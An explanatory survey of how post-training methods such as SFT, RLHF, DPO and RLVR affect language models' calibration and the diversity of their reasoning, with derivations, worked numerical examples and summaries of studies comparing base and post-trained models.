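# Overconfidence after post-training and the diversity of language models' reasoning

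## What confidence, calibration and diversity of reasoning mean, and how they are measured

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it writes by sampling one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. They then usually train it further to follow instructions, please human raters or solve problems whose answers a program can check. This second phase, called post-training, has two well-documented side effects. It tends to make a model's confidence match its accuracy less closely, even where accuracy improves, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. It also makes repeated responses to the same prompt more alike, which Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) call output diversity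 collapse in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

Whether overconfidence leads to less diverse reasoning depends greatly on which kind of confidence one measures and on what one compares to decide whether two responses differ. The link seems plausible because a model with no doubt about the answer would seem likely to give similar responses.

### Base models and post-training

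A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. It has been trained only to give high probability to the token that came next in its training text, so it continues a prompt as that text might have continued. Olmo 3, a family of models with public weights and training data, shows the scale of this training. According to Karouzos and colleagues, its 7-billion-parameter base model was trained on 6 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion in a second phase, before its developers extended it to long inputs.

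Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token loss from pretraining but trains the model on example responses to prompts. When the examples are instructions with answers, it is usually called instruction tuning. The responses can come from people or from another model, called the "teacher". In the Think branch of Olmo 3, which reasons at length before it answers, this stage uses about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

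In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare responses, and developers fit a reward model that predicts the raters' preferences. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, rather than to imitate examples. They usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to the model it started from.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3's Think branch trains on about 200,000 such pairs.

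Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of raters to check a model's answers. The model attempts each problem several times, the program checks each attempt (for example, the final number in a mathematics problem or the unit tests for a piece of code), and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed. Olmo 3's developers ran this stage on about 105,000 prompts after SFT and DPO. In a separate branch, RL-Zero, they applied it directly to the base model. Released models with "Instruct" in their names, including Olmo 3's, have often been through several of these stages. Comparing such a model with its base model measures the combined effect of those stages.

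### Rationales and repeated sampling

A rationale is the reasoning text that a model writes to reach or support an answer. Asked how many cars are in a parking lot that holds three after two more arrive, a model may write that there are 3 cars already and that 3 + 2 = 5 before answering 5. Because the model draws its tokens at random, a second attempt usually gives a different rationale and may give a different answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. A low temperature concentrates them on the most probable tokens, while a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

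*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) gives an example in which the base version of Mistral-7B answers a multiple-choice question about why the smell of perfume from an open bottle spreads through a classroom. The model produces five rationales, all of which conclude that the answer is diffusion. One starts from the high concentration of molecules near the bottle. Another rules out osmosis and the two options about cells, which leaves diffusion.

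Sampling settings differ between studies. Proskurina and colleagues drew five rationales per question at a temperature of 0.7, with at most 100 new tokens each, while Karouzos and colleagues drew sixteen outputs at 0.6 and allowed more than 32,000 tokens. Diversity scores can therefore be compared directly only between models sampled under the same settings, not between these two studies.

Sampling a model repeatedly can also improve its answers. Majority voting, or self-consistency, samples several reasoning paths for a question and takes the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct reasoning paths, even when varied, reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. With forty samples per question,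 voting raised the accuracy of the PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For independent samples that are each right with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model can have a high pass@k and still usually get the wrong answer by majority vote. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, with the rest scattered, then sixteen samples have about a 97% chance of containing the right answer at least once. Majority voting is still more likely to pick the wrong one, and increasingly so as more samples are drawn. Pass@k counts a correct sample even if a user without a checker could not pick it out.

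### Three kinds of confidence

Likelihood confidence is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to its chosen answer. For multiple-choice questions, Proskurina and colleagues take the model's score for each option, rescale the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and treat the option with the highest as the answer. They also report the choice entropy over m options,

H_choice = −Σ p_j log p_j / log m,

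which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. For longer texts the counterpart is the product of the token probabilities. That product shrinks with every added token, so researchers often take its T-th root for a text of T tokens. Even for multiple choice, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, the decision about which tokens represent the answer affects the result.

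A model's measured confidence also depends on when it is measured. Before the rationale, the probability of an answer covers all the ways the reasoning might go. By the end, the rationale has usually settled the answer. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) tracked the entropy of the answer along chains of reasoning in seven categories of mathematics, and found that it fell steadily from step to step on chains that ended correctly. A model that reaches each of two answers half the time can therefore appear undecided before it reasons and certain afterwards on every sample.

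Verbalized confidence is the probability of being right that the model states in words or numbers. Proskurina and colleagues first select an answer by likelihood, then show the model the question with that answer and ask for a number between 0 and 1. Without the first step, the model might rate a different answer from the one under study. Verbalized confidence is the kind that users see, and researchers can elicit it for almost any task. However, it is sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt, and it conflates whether the model has any information about its own reliability with whether it states that information accurately.

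Agreement confidence is the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer, which *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) states as a formula. If seven of ten samples give 18, agreement confidence is 70%. This figure is only an estimate. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats the underlying quantity as the chance that a new sample matches a given answer, so checking whether one extra sample matches gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of it. A match may mean the same number in mathematics or the same meaning in open questions, and a stricter rule lowers the measured confidence.

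Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse, so these measures are not interchangeable.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are right. Take ten answers, each at 90% confidence. If nine are right, the model is calibrated on them; if only six are, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 points, and it is overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to answers with varying confidence. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers n_b in the bin out of N overall:

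ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|.

The ten answers above all fall in one bin, and their ECE is 0.30.

ECE depends on the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify. Because it uses absolute differences, it also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Proskurina and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 80.6% of the grade-school science questions in ARC-Easy, while its average stated confidence was 49.6%. Its ECE for verbalized confidence was 35.3 points, nearly all of which must be underconfidence.

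A more awkward weakness is that a model can reach an ECE of zero by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence. If the model in the ten-answer example had given 60% every time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not distinguish the six right answers from the four wrong ones. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalizes this. It is 0.33 if the model gives 90% throughout, 0.24 if it gives 60% throughout, and 0 if it gives 100% for the six right answers and 0% for the four wrong ones. AUROC, another common score, measures only whether right answers tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Adding the same amount to every confidence leaves it unchanged, so it cannot detect overconfidence.

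### Four objects of comparison

Research on the variety of model outputs has no settled vocabulary, as Dhingra (2026) complains. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* treats the reasoning path and the final outcome as separate levels, with variation having different value at each. For rationales, it is useful to sort measures of diversity by whether they compare wording, meaning, final answers, or solution methods.

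Measures of diversity in wording count shared strings. The distinct-bigram ratio pools the rationales for a question and divides the number of distinct pairs of adjacent tokens by the total number of pairs. Self-BLEU uses a measure from machine translation to score each rationale's overlap with the others, then averages the scores. Researchers often report 1 minus Self-BLEU, so that higher values mean more variety. The two measures can disagree because repetition within a single rationale lowers the distinct-bigram ratio even when the rationales have little in common. Longer texts also tend to have lower ratios because they repeat more pairs by chance. Karouzos and colleagues correct for length by dividing the count of unique sequences by the count expected from random draws of the same length. Such corrections don't account for paraphrase, so two rationales that make the same argument in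 different words still score as different.

Some diversity measures compare the meaning of texts rather than their wording. A separate network, the embedding model, maps each text to a vector, and the diversity score is the mean cosine distance between the vectors. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposes another score, which starts from a matrix of similarities between n texts. Dividing the matrix by n makes its eigenvalues λ_i sum to 1, and the Vendi score is then exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i). This is an effective number of dissimilar texts, which is 1 if all are identical and n if all are completely dissimilar. For example, four rationales that consist of two unrelated pairs of duplicates have eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0, and a score of 2. When both scores use the same embeddings, as in the work of Karouzos and colleagues, agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Diversity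 of wording and diversity of meaning can change in opposite directions between training stages.

A diversity score also depends on which text it covers. Karouzos and colleagues remove the Think models' reasoning traces before measuring, so their figures for those models describe the variety of the responses that follow the reasoning.

Answer diversity measures variation only in a model's final answers. It is computed by grouping the sampled answers, by meaning where several phrasings are possible, and taking the entropy of the group shares. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) treats low entropy as a sign of reliability when selecting a model's own outputs for further training. This entropy doesn't measure how the model reached its answers, though papers sometimes present it that way. *Is Depth All You Need?* (2025), for example, reports the entropy of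 predictions as reasoning path diversity. The five perfume rationales would score zero on that measure because they all give the same answer.

By diverse reasoning, most people probably mean different methods of solution, which are the hardest kind of diversity to measure. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two correct solutions to a mathematics problem as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in the mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in the viewpoint (coordinates versus classical geometry, for instance). Two annotators judged the same 80 pairs of solutions by this definition and agreed on 80% of them.

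Bigram distance and embedding distance matched those labels poorly, for two reasons. First, correct solutions to the same problem share much of their text whatever method they use, such as restated conditions and the format of the answer. The median word overlap was 61.2%, and both distances were much worse at distinguishing same-method pairs from different-method pairs on problems with high overlap. Second, light rewriting, comparable to changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, was enough to push same-method pairs further apart than different-method pairs.

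Lee and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.2, sort correct solutions into clusters by approach. It matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs. With its clusters as the reference, the older measures could distinguish a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three. The clustering covers only correct solutions to problems that have at least three approaches. Human agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so in some fields a new method is hard to tell from a variant of an old one.

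### How far confidence constrains reasoning

Entropy puts answers and rationales on one scale. For outcomes with probabilities p_i it equals −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, in bits: 1 bit for two equally likely outcomes, 2 bits for four. Fix a question, and let R be the rationale and A the answer. The joint entropy of the pair splits in two ways, so that H(R) + H(A|R) = H(A) + H(R|A). If each rationale ends in one answer, then R determines A, the term H(A|R) is zero, and

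H(R) = H(A) + H(R|A).

The diversity of rationales is the diversity of answers plus the diversity that remains among rationales with the same answer. (Where the same text can lead to either of two answers, H(A|R) is not zero and one has to keep the longer form.)

A model that is certain of its answer can have more varied reasoning than one that is not. If a model splits evenly between two answers and has exactly one rationale for each, the answer entropy H(A) is 1 bit, the entropy of the rationales given the answer, H(R|A), is 0, and the total rationale entropy is 1 bit. If a second model always gives the same answer but reaches it by four equally likely rationales, H(A) is 0, H(R|A) is 2 bits, and the total rationale entropy is 2 bits.

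High confidence in an answer limits answer diversity but not rationale diversity. With four options and 90% of the probability on one of them, H(A) cannot exceed about 0.63 bits, and at 99% it cannot exceed about 0.10 bits. H(R|A) has no such limit at any level of confidence. Low rationale diversity, however, does limit answer diversity. Because H(R|A) is never negative, H(R) is at least as large as H(A), so a model that can produce only one rationale will produce only one answer.

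The answer to a four-option question has at most 2 bits of entropy, whereas a 100-token rationale with one bit of uncertainty per token has 100. If training removed all doubt about the answer but didn't change H(R|A), the entropy of the rationale given the answer, the total would fall by at most 2 bits, from 100 to 98. A large loss of rationale entropy must therefore come mostly from a fall in H(R|A).

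A model can have high entropy without reasoning well or even in varied ways. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) argues this for two entropy measures used in reinforcement learning. Token entropy averages the uncertainty at each step, and a model can keep it high by choosing at random among plausible tokens that don't advance the reasoning. Sequence entropy, which is H(R) when the sequence is the rationale, treats valid and invalid reasoning alike, and invalid reasoning is far more plentiful. Applying the decomposition again separates method from phrasing. If each rationale follows one method M, then H(R|A) = H(M|A) + H(R|A,M). Paraphrasing adds to H(R|A,M), while approach clusters of the kind Lee and colleagues use are meant to measure H(M|A).

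Everything above concerns one question at a time. *RAGEN-2* (2026) compares reasoning across questions by splitting its entropy into the entropy within each prompt and the mutual information between prompt and reasoning, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. A model that used the same set of phrases for every question could have high entropy within each prompt but mutual information close to zero.

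### Agreement confidence and answer diversity

Researchers compute agreement confidence and answer diversity from the same sampled answers. A correlation between the two follows from how they are defined, so it cannot show whether confidence narrows reasoning. If ten samples split nine to one, agreement confidence is 90% and answer entropy is 0.47 bits; if they split five to five, the figures are 50% and 1 bit. *CaliDist* (2026) includes a score that makes the overlap explicit by defining confidence as 1 minus the normalized entropy of the sampled answers. The link is looser with more than two distinct answers, since a split of five, one, one, one, one and one also gives 50% agreement but has an entropy of about 2.2 bits.

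Agreement confidence may or may not match accuracy, so its calibration still has to be tested empirically. Testing the causal claim, however, requires a confidence measure that doesn't come from the same set of samples, such as the likelihood of the options before any reasoning or a verbalized probability from a separate prompt. It also requires measuring diversity among rationales that end in the same answer, because differences between answers would otherwise enter the diversity measure through H(A).

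## What the training objectives predict

Each post-training method optimizes a specific objective, so we can derive the optimal output distribution for it. Training uses finitely many samples and steps, so it often produces a different distribution. Some losses of diversity follow from the optimum itself, while others arise only during training toward it.

### Copying a teacher

SFT minimizes the average of −log π(y) over the example responses, where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to response y. If the teacher's responses follow a distribution q, the expected loss is

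H(q) + KL(q‖π).

The first term is the entropy of the teacher's responses, which does not depend on the student. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q(y) log(q(y)/π(y)), which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when π = q, where the student's responses are as varied as the teacher's.

Suppose a base model solves a geometry problem with coordinates half the time and with classical theorems the other half, while the teacher uses coordinates 90% of the time. If the base model is trained to match the teacher perfectly, its entropy over methods falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. If the teacher were more varied than the base model, the same loss would increase that entropy. With finite data and only one response per prompt, however, the training loss is lowest when the model has memorized that response, so the remaining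 variety depends on how much the model generalizes from other prompts.

A small part of the data can leave a visible trace. Hamilton and Mimno, whose work *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes, traced one open model's recurring "Elias" and lighthouse stories to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. However, narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be either less or more varied than the data they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. ("Mode collapse" is the usual name for outputs that concentrate on a few types.)

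The loss also favours calibration, since it is lowest when probabilities match frequencies in the data. But calibration and diverse reasoning need not change together. If a teacher gives the same mix of answers as the base model but writes every rationale to one template, its student would lose H(R|A), the entropy of rationales that share an answer, with no change in its confidence.

### Reward with a KL penalty

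In RLHF, developers look for the distribution π that maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model (usually the model after SFT) and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest, at zero, when π = π*. So π* is the exact optimum. Physicists know the form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

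Z cancels when one compares two responses:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

The odds of one response over another are their odds before training, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward. A smaller β makes that factor more extreme.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always produces the response with the highest reward. Any diversity is then a sign of unfinished training. With the penalty, the optimal policy gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference model can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true only in a very weak sense, because a response with a nonzero probability as low as 10⁻⁴⁰ will never be seen in practice.

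### A 60% preference

Suppose two equally good rationales are equally likely under the reference model, and 60% of raters prefer one of them. Reward models usually assume that the odds of preferring one response to another are the exponential of their difference in reward (the Bradley–Terry model), so odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At β = 1, the optimum gives the preferred rationale 60% of the probability, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. At β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, and the preferred rationale gets about 98%.

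Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general form in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share p of raters prefers y to y′, the optimal probability of y is proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/β), and that of y′ to π_ref(y′) · (1 − p)^(1/β). The result also covers DPO, because DPO fits the same preference odds and treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises p and 1 − p to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows what the formula gives for two responses that start out equally likely.

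| Raters who prefer the response | Its probability at β = 1 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues say that a model would nearly always pick the same word even when choosing between two synonyms. The top row suggests that this is right at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 two options with nearly equal rewards stay about equally likely. If the rewards are exactly equal, training doesn't change the reference model's odds between them at any β.

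Their example for reasoning is a hard geometry problem. Of the preferred samples, 60% use classical methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the solution. Sixteen samples would almost certainly include an attempt with coordinates at β = 1, but the chance falls to about 24% at β = 0.1.

The same formula produces overconfidence if the two responses are different answers to a factual question. If the answer preferred by 60% of raters is right 60% of the time, the model's likelihood confidence is calibrated at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the model assigns that answer 98% probability, though it is still right only 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues make this connection and expect the optimal distribution to be poorly calibrated. They also concede that some sharpening can help. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the preference dataset they use, and much of that disagreement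 may be noise, in which case leaning toward the majority filters out errors much as majority voting does. This would improve the choice of answer but wouldn't justify 98% confidence in it.

They blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity, which sounds odd given that weakening the penalty makes the loss worse. What they mean is that one coefficient does two jobs. The penalty can be split as

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y),

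where the first term favours variety and the second favours text that the reference model finds likely. Giving the entropy its own weight α changes the optimum to π_ref^(β/α) · p^(1/α). At α = 1 the model reproduces the raters' 60 to 40 split whatever β is, provided that the reference model had no preference of its own.

### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, apply the ratio formula to rewards of any kind and find that, under common settings, the objective often has no diverse solution. In those cases, better exploration or more computation would only bring the model closer to a narrow solution. With β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 between two initially equally likely responses makes the higher-scoring one e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times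 as likely as the other. Reward models rarely give two good responses identical scores, so one of them gets almost all the probability.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning to minimizing the "reverse" KL divergence, KL(π‖p), which tends to concentrate π on one peak of the target p. GX-Chen and colleagues had argued that this intuition comes from models too rigid to fit their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks exactly by minimizing the divergence in either direction, so the outcome depends on whether the target has two peaks.

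They also examine a penalty of KL(π_ref‖π), the "forward" direction, which some researchers adopted hoping to cover more of the distribution. Its optimum is βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This optimum belongs to a different family of distributions, but it too can put nearly all its probability on one peak.

When one response has a higher reward than another but a lower probability under the reference model, β determines which one the objective favors. In one of the paper's simulations, two good outcomes had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts that the preference flips when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

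The mathematics is hard to dispute, but the word "designed" makes the result sound more universal than it is. A reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 10⁴³ at β = 0.001, but by about 22,000 at β = 0.01 and by 2.7 at β = 0.1. Developers also rarely train to convergence, so the optimum indicates the direction of training, but a given model may be far from it. GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution diverse only if all high-reward responses have high probability. A model that inherits a lopsided distribution and keeps it doesn't meet this definition, even though post-training didn't reduce its diversity.

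### Raters' preference for familiar text

The reward itself may favour responses that were already likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that is familiar, fluent and predictable, and they cite psychological work on how mere exposure and ease of processing make things more likeable. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

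plus a noise term. Here r_true is the real usefulness of the response, and α (unrelated to the entropy weight above) is the strength of the bias toward text that a base model finds typical.

For evidence they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, then computed each response's log-likelihood per token under two base models. The more typical response, meaning the one with the higher log-likelihood per token, tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

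Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. If two responses are equally useful, odds of 3 to 1 under the reference model become 3^γ to 1, or 9 to 1 when γ = 2. Even a reward model that fit the ratings perfectly would not prevent this, because the bias is in the ratings.

This mechanism can also make a model overconfident. Suppose raters can't tell which of two answers is right, and the reference model assigns 75% probability to its top answer, which is right 75% of the time. With γ = 2, that probability rises to 90%. The top answer doesn't change, so its accuracy stays at 75% and the model becomes overconfident by 15 points.

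The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Putting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 into the formula gives γ = 6.7, which would be drastic. But the estimate of α uses log-likelihood per token, whereas the exponent applies to the probability of the whole response. If raters respond to average familiarity per token, the exponent for responses of equal length T is 1 + α/(βT), or only about 1.06 for a 100-token rationale. Part of α could also reflect real quality, because two responses with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity, and text that is more likely under a base model may be better written.

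### Right-or-wrong rewards

RLVR uses no raters and gives each correct response a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The exponential factor is therefore the same for all correct responses and cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. Consider a model with three possible rationales for a problem: two correct ones with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.6. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives the correct rationales probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the wrong one less than 0.0001. The model is now almost certain of the answer, but the first correct rationale is still three times as likely as the second, and the entropy between them is still 0.81 bits.

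GX-Chen and colleagues present this case as a failure, because the objective never promotes a rare correct response relative to a common one. It doesn't demote the rare response either. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that each correct response gains probability in proportion to what it had. In the example, the gains are 0.45 and 0.15. Proportional gains leave ratios unchanged, so they cannot narrow the distribution of correct responses, although the paper lists this "reinforcement bias" as a cause of diversity collapse.

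Their other result, on "selection bias", can explain how a rarer correct rationale loses share. Training rewards only the correct responses that the model samples. In eight attempts, the model samples the rationale with probability 0.3 at least once 94% of the time, but the one with probability 0.1 only 57% of the time. If the model doesn't sample the rarer one, that rationale gets the same reward as a wrong response in their analysis, and its share falls.

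### What a training step does

Even with unlimited samples, the usual training step doesn't preserve the ratio. A policy-gradient method adjusts the model's logits (the raw scores that are exponentiated and rescaled into probabilities) to raise the expected reward. GRPO, a widely used version, samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. Without a KL penalty, the expected change in the logit of response i is the step size times p_i(r_i − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. If two responses earn the same above-average reward, the more probable one therefore gets the larger expected increase. *CGL* (2026) derives this formula and calls the consequence a Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

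In the example, r̄ is 0.4. A correct rationale is therefore 0.6 above average and the wrong one 0.4 below. With a step size of 1 the logits change by

- 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the common correct rationale,
- 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the rare correct rationale,
- 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24 for the wrong one.

After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.38, 0.11 and 0.50. Both correct rationales are now more likely, but the ratio between them has grown from 3.0 to 3 · e^0.12, about 3.4. If training continues in very small steps, the ratio reaches about 8 when the model is right 90% of the time and about 24 when it is right 99% of the time. At 99%, the entropy between the two correct rationales has fallen from 0.81 bits to 0.24.

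Common rationales gain on rare ones because they are sampled more often. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that a single sample of a rare response moves its logit more than a single sample of a common one. But in cases like this, the common response is sampled so much more often that its logit moves more in total. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found the same pattern in a simulation of GRPO with three correct tokens. The ratios between the tokens' probabilities kept growing while the total probability of a correct token stayed high, and collapse was faster when the starting probabilities were less equal. A token that became too rare to be sampled did not recover.

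Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version for very small steps. The log-ratio of two outcomes changes at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j, where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, the reward minus the average. They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the ratio grows exponentially. The claim of exponential growth is too strong when rewards are right-or-wrong. The advantage of a correct response is then 1 minus the total probability of all correct responses, so it shrinks toward zero as the model improves, and the ratio grows more and more slowly.

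They also say the result holds with or without a KL penalty, provided the objective remains expected reward. But adding a penalty changes the objective, and the penalty's pull toward the reference model grows as the ratio drifts. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested this in a toy problem with 100 actions and two separate rewarded regions. GRPO covered both regions at every positive penalty weight β they tried. Sinha and colleagues, however, found that in a grid task with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one, despite an entropy bonus. The exact optimum with such a bonus treats all four alike, so the collapse must have come from the training process.

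Which result is more relevant depends on whether developers use the penalty, and *SAGE* (2026) lists several recent RLVR methods that drop it. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without the penalty, a policy gradient with right-or-wrong rewards optimizes only the total probability of correct responses. A model that splits its samples evenly between two correct rationales scores the same as one that always uses the first, so which of these models results depends on the training steps. These calculations treat each rationale as having its own independent logit. In a real model, rationales share parameters, so rewarding one also makes similar ones more likely, by an amount the calculations don't give.

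A related method, the self-distillation that Nicolicioiu and colleagues study, narrows the distribution even at its exact optimum. The teacher is the model itself, given one of its own correct attempts, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A common rationale is more likely to be the attempt shown, which raises the teacher's probability of similar rationales. The probability ratio of a common correct rationale to a rarer one therefore grows whenever the attempts shown support the common one more than the rarer one. In their toy problem, self-distillation ended in a single region at every value of β.

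### When confidence and diversity move together

Preference training with a small β causes both overconfidence and a loss of diversity. For example, a model might be able to give two answers, each by either of two methods, with all four rationales equally likely before training. Raters favour one answer 60 to 40 and, independently, one method 60 to 40. After training at β = 0.1, the model gives the favoured answer 98% of the time and uses the favoured method just as often. The entropy over answers falls from 1 bit to about 0.12, as does the entropy over methods. Both drops result from raising the raters' odds to the tenth power, so neither causes the other.

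If the raters had no preference between methods, confidence would still rise to 98%, but the methods would remain evenly split. More generally, when the reward depends only on the final answer, the optimal policy changes the probability of each answer but keeps the reference model's distribution of rationales for that answer. If raters cared only about the method, and the reference model used both methods equally often for each answer, training would reduce the diversity of methods without affecting confidence. The familiarity bias affects both confidence and the diversity of methods, because it favours whatever the reference model already assigned high probability.

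A right-or-wrong reward depends only on the answer, so at the exact optimum with a KL penalty, the model's confidence can rise to nearly 1 without reducing diversity among correct rationales. This rise isn't necessarily overconfidence, because accuracy on the training problems rises with it. The formula for this optimum doesn't determine whether the model becomes equally confident in wrong answers to new problems.

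Policy-gradient steps without the penalty narrow the correct rationales as confidence grows, but the model's certainty about the answer does not cause this narrowing. The updates to the two correct rationales differ by (p₁ − p₂)(1 − C), where C is the probability of answering correctly. For a given gap between p₁ and p₂, the push toward the more common rationale is therefore weaker when the model is more certain of the right answer.

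## Base and post-trained models compared on calibration

Preference training with a small β should give the favoured answer more probability than its accuracy warrants, but SFT does not necessarily do this. Researchers can test this by asking a base model and its post-trained version the same questions. Most such comparisons find overconfidence after preference training. The results for SFT are mixed. Base models that reason step by step before answering mathematics problems are underconfident.

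### Early studies

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They measured likelihood confidence, the probability a model assigns to the letter of its chosen option. Their RLHF models looked miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature corrected much of the miscalibration. This correction works when training has sharpened the whole distribution evenly. For example, if post-training raised every probability to the power γ and rescaled the results to sum to one, a temperature of γ would exactly reverse the change.

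OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the loss of calibration after post-training widely known with two plots. On part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the pretrained GPT-4 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 and the post-trained model 0.074. The plots compare only the start and the end of post-training, so they don't show which stage worsened calibration.

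Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tried to separate the effects of the training stages. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for three epochs (passes through the data) on equal-sized samples of either Alpaca, an instruction dataset generated by a GPT model, or OpenAssistant, one written by volunteers. Instruction tuning generally raised the ECE of the model's token probabilities on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia articles and MMLU, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and the harm grew with each epoch. On MMLU, the first epoch on OpenAssistant improved calibration, but later epochs worsened it.

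Zhu and colleagues suspect that the uniformity of Alpaca's responses harmed calibration. They found that these responses cluster more tightly by meaning than OpenAssistant's, but the datasets also differ in other ways. The harm was slight when they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices.

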